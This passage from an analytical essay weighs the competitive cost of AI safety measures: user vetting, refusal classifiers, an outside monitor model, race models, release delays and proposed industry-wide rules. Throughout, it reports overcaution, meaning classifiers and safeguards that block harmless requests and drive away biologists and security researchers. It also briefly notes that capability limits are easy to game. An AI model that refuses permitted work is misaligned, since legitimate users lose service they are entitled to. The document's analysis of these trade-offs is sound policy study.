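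Suppose that, in the earlier example, 6,000 of the 9,999 harmless requests blocked came from biologists and security professionals, and that the programme approves the people who sent 4,000 of them. The number of harmless requests blocked falls to 5,999. If no attacker gets approval, the screen still catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. But if the developer mistakenly approves someone who sends 10 of those 100, the number caught falls to about 86. Vetting has to be quite accurate, because one mistaken approval can let through a good many harmful requests that the screen would have caught.

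Strict vetting leaves out many people with legitimate needs. Anthropic first planned to admit only a small number of researchers to its biology programme. By June, Glasswing had grown to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries, but most security work happens outside those organisations. Independent researchers, students and volunteers who maintain free software are likely to find it harder than large companies to prove who they are and why they need access. Also in June, the government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 before those in other countries.

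The programmes also do little for people who trigger the safeguards by accident. A programmer who asks for secure code probably doesn't think of it as security work and has no reason to apply. To help those users, the developer has to make the classifier more precise, as Anthropic did for patients and students in August.

Vetting users is harder in emergencies, because an organisation under attack can't wait for a developer's approval, and one that has never been attacked may see no reason to apply in advance. A developer could approve emergency response teams beforehand and let them work for any organisation that needs help, but the victim would then have to share its logs and any stolen credentials with both the team and the developer.

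## Whether safety measures put a developer at a competitive disadvantage

During an attack, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 after other developers' safeguards blocked its requests, so those developers lost the work to a rival. Losses like this make up the competitiveness tax. If the tax is large, careful developers will have to drop their precautions or give up the market to less careful ones.

AI researchers usually call the competitive disadvantage of safety measures the alignment tax. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, used the term in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, for the extra cost of building an AI system that does what its developers intend. He separated work that lowers the tax from work that makes developers willing to accept it. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing Three Alignment Taxes* (2022) divides the tax into lost performance, added development cost, and delayed release.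 Companies that sell their models can also lose customers over refusals or privacy rules, even if the model scores well on tests.

Developers can reduce one part of the tax by increasing another. For example, Anthropic shortened the delay to Fable 5's release by using a crude biology classifier, but the classifier drove biologists away. A study that measures only one part can therefore miss most of the tax.

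### Why rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this pressure, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. The report version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four variables:

- The number of teams is n.
- Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill decides the race, and a low μ means that skipping precautions does.
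- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, they take full precautions.

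If the teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, for a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

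The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in this model. Better information does too, because a team skimps on safety when it knows it is weak, or when it leads and sees a rival close behind. More teams can also raise the risk, but they sometimes lower it. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five is more likely to be strong enough not to skimp on safety.

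The model doesn't test whether safety measures reduce capability, because it assumes that every unit of safety removes a unit of capability. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, whereas today's AI companies share a market.

In the model, a common rule requiring every team to choose s = 1 would lower all their scores by the same amount. The most capable team would still win, and there would be no disaster.

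### Lost performance

Early evidence suggested that safety measures could improve a model's performance. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI created InstructGPT by training versions of GPT-3 on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing in ordinary text recovered most of the loss. For the largest model, the training took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed.

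But this training mainly taught the model to do what users asked, so it's not surprising that users liked it. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can make it less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Training on short refusals made the model much safer but cut its accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31%. Training on examples that included reasoning about the request before the answer cut accuracy by only about 7%, but the model then answered many more harmful requests than the one trained on short refusals.

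A developer can avoid much of this loss by leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate monitor. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a small model to follow a conversation and decide before each answer whether to intervene. It can instruct the main model to ask about the user's purpose, leave something out, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. The training gave equal weight to harmless outcomes and to using these instructions sparingly.

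One experiment tested the monitor on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters, and compared this setup with a safety-trained version of the same model.

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Following instructions over long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.1% | 38.9% | 46.5% |
| With the outside monitor | 71.9% | 42.2% | 45.4% |
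| Safety-trained version | 63.1% | 34.8% | 35.9% |

The monitor cut the share of conversations with a harmful answer from 42.4% to 0.8% when simulated users pursued a harmful goal over several turns. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 21.2% to 21.9%. The small loss in general knowledge came mostly from law and medicine, where the monitor sometimes misclassified exam questions as requests from real patients or clients.

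The monitor also makes users wait longer. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average wait per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, or 34%. The comparison with safety training is also rough, because other researchers made the safety-trained version and Guo and colleagues did not adjust the two methods to be equally safe. A gentler version of the training might have reduced performance less. Still, the gap is large, with a loss of nine points from safety training and a fifth of a point from the monitor. Anthropic's two-stage screen, which adds little overhead, is consistent with this result.

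### Lost customers

Fable 5 was among the leading models on general tests despite its safeguards. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests of economically useful work into one index. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 60 on this index with its fallbacks on, while the less restricted Opus 5 scored 61 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.

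The one-point gap between Anthropic's two models doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards, since the models differ in other ways. Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 would be better, but an index of general office and programming work would still capture little of the safeguards' effect on virologists.

Opus 5 shows how a developer can win back customers it has annoyed. Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology and chemistry, so it let the model answer questions on those subjects without a fallback. Customers also had other reasons to switch, since Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task on the index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, and Anthropic didn't keep Opus 5 users' data for 30 days.

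Constantin (2026) writes in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said rivals sometimes use the company's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. Amodei didn't say how many sales Anthropic lost as a result.

Anthropic's revenue doesn't show whether safeguards put it at a disadvantage. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the safeguards clearly didn't cripple the company. But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47% in the first full quarter after Fable 5's launch. Safeguards might have contributed, and so might prices, competition or the difficulty of growing so fast for long. If safeguards had reduced sales by a tenth, revenue without them would have been $18.9 billion, but nobody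 outside the company could tell this from the accounts.

### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards and released them to the general public. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, and wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

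Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On November 30 he announced another delay, postponing the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (parameters). No incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of its capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards.

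Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If rivals don't slow down, the sums are simple:

| Position before the delay | After one six-week delay | If the same happens for three models in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the rival | 6 weeks behind | 18 weeks behind |
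| 3 months (13 weeks) ahead | 7 weeks ahead | 5 weeks behind |
| 6 months (26 weeks) ahead | 20 weeks ahead | 8 weeks ahead |

The developer loses six weeks in every case, but the commercial damage can differ greatly. If customers buy the best model available, a developer three months ahead keeps them as long as it still leads. A developer level with its rival loses them for six weeks, and some may not come back. If each week of lead is worth the same amount, for example because it allows higher prices, both developers lose equally. A clear leader therefore loses no more from one delay than a level developer does, and may lose less, but three such delays would erase a three-month lead.

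Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed in the comments about whether this delay was a real sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another wrote that OpenAI had slowed by about as much that autumn because of safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest competitor.

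The delay also slows progress less than its length suggests. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Because Anthropic's other research continues, a product can arrive six weeks late while the underlying research falls only a few days behind. The delay isn't pointless, since its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Better security also has commercial value, because a rival that stole the weights would have the model without paying to train it.

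Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially because Amodei was also proposing rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

### Whether restraint only helps the unrestrained

Many people who work on AI think that no developer can slow down much alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter now signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

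A comment on StanislavKrym's post gives rough numbers for the case against stopping alone. Stopping looks like a mistake to a careful developer who thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does.

But that depends on how likely somebody else is to go ahead. If the developer stops, and the chance that another builds the technology anyway is p, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.6p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.4p. This is above 80% whenever p is below a half. A world without the technology counts as a success here, so somebody who expects great benefits from AI would want p to be lower than a half before stopping. The argument for staying in the race is therefore strong if several rivals are close behind and much weaker if only one is, particularly if that rival would also stop.

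Amodei argues that a careful company can also lead others to be more careful, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. If he is right, some safety measures attract enough talent to make up for any competitive disadvantage they cause.

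Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays at the front to set an example speeds up everyone else. Some evidence suggests that precautions do spread. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing severe AI risks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. But governments were also asking for such frameworks, and publishing one may place little burden on a company.

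### Rules that bind every developer

A rule that applies to all competitors should remove most of the disadvantage, as in the race model. Southern legislatures made their rules binding on every slaveholder for a similar reason. For AI developers, the difficulty is finding a rule that covers every serious rival and that none can easily evade.

Amodei proposes a federal law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require:

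- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally;
- tests by government agencies or outside bodies that they license;
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company uses a much more capable model to improve future ones;
- matching improvements in safety and security before a model may pass certain levels of capability.

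The government could also block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

Anthropic is trying the wait alone, for 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving towards a canyon in thick fog. Lifland is more positive. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's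 model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. They are also relevant to the objection about China, because if the American lead is at least six months, a legally required wait that delays companies by up to five months would use up most of the lead but not all of it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead, so he wants an agreement with China. A national law stops safety measures from putting one American company at a disadvantage to another, but all of them remain at a disadvantage to foreign companies.

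OpenAI proposes limits on capability itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on such limits and to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

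Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A company could then keep its model's perplexity above the limit while the model became much better at research or hacking. Companies that followed the spirit of the rule would fall behind those that followed only its wording, which would bring back the competitive disadvantage.

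Agreements between competitors also raise legal problems. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes an accusation that the companies want to "form a cartel".

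The subscribers have a point about the economics, whatever the legal merits of their case. If all the companies slow down together, none loses customers to the others, but customers wait longer for better models and may pay more. This shifts the burden of the precautions from the careful developer to everyone who buys AI, which is fair if the precautions protect the public but unfair if they mainly protect profits.

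David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks safety measures mainly protect profits. In September he argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Axios reported that in December he called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but also worries about letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

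Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so. But six weeks is a small step, and a common rule would relieve the pressure to stop there. His charge of regulatory capture is stronger when a rule has fixed costs. In a hypothetical example, a $50 million assessment would take 0.3% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue but 25% of the revenue of a company that earned $200 million. Exempting small developers would help, although one of them might build something dangerous. A waiting period is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it most burdens the companies whose models contribute most to their own research, including Anthropic.

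### Evidence from environmental rules

Economists have long tested a similar claim, that strict pollution rules drive business to places with lax ones. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found little evidence of a large effect. Pollution control made up only a small share of most industries' costs, and many of their foreign competitors faced similar rules.

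Later studies with better data did find losses. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) compared American factories in counties that had to meet stricter air pollution rules with factories elsewhere. The rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants by about 4.8%. Greenstone (2002) found that the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs over fifteen years, relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the less regulated counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer. Likewise, a customer who leaves a restricted AI model for an unrestricted one is a loss to the developer but not to the industry.

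Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*. Places that regulated first suffered in trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in the short run and in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects were small compared with other influences on where companies do business, such as the quality of local workers.

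They also assessed Porter and van der Linde's (1995) more hopeful theory that well-designed rules can make companies more competitive by forcing them to innovate. Environmental rules did lead to more inventions in cleaner technology, but the benefits to the regulated companies generally didn't cover their costs. AI safety measures have a similarly mixed record. Claude Code's sandbox made the product more useful, while Fable 5's biology safeguards still shut out many researchers.

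The comparison with manufacturing is closest for ordinary sales, where the costs also fall heavily on a few kinds of customer. Even there, AI developers are more exposed to competition than manufacturers, because a software company can switch to another model in days, while moving a factory takes years. The comparison is much weaker for the race to automate AI research. A steel mill that is 5% less productive than its rivals can stay in business for decades, but an AI developer may fear that a rival a few months ahead will use its models to extend its lead.
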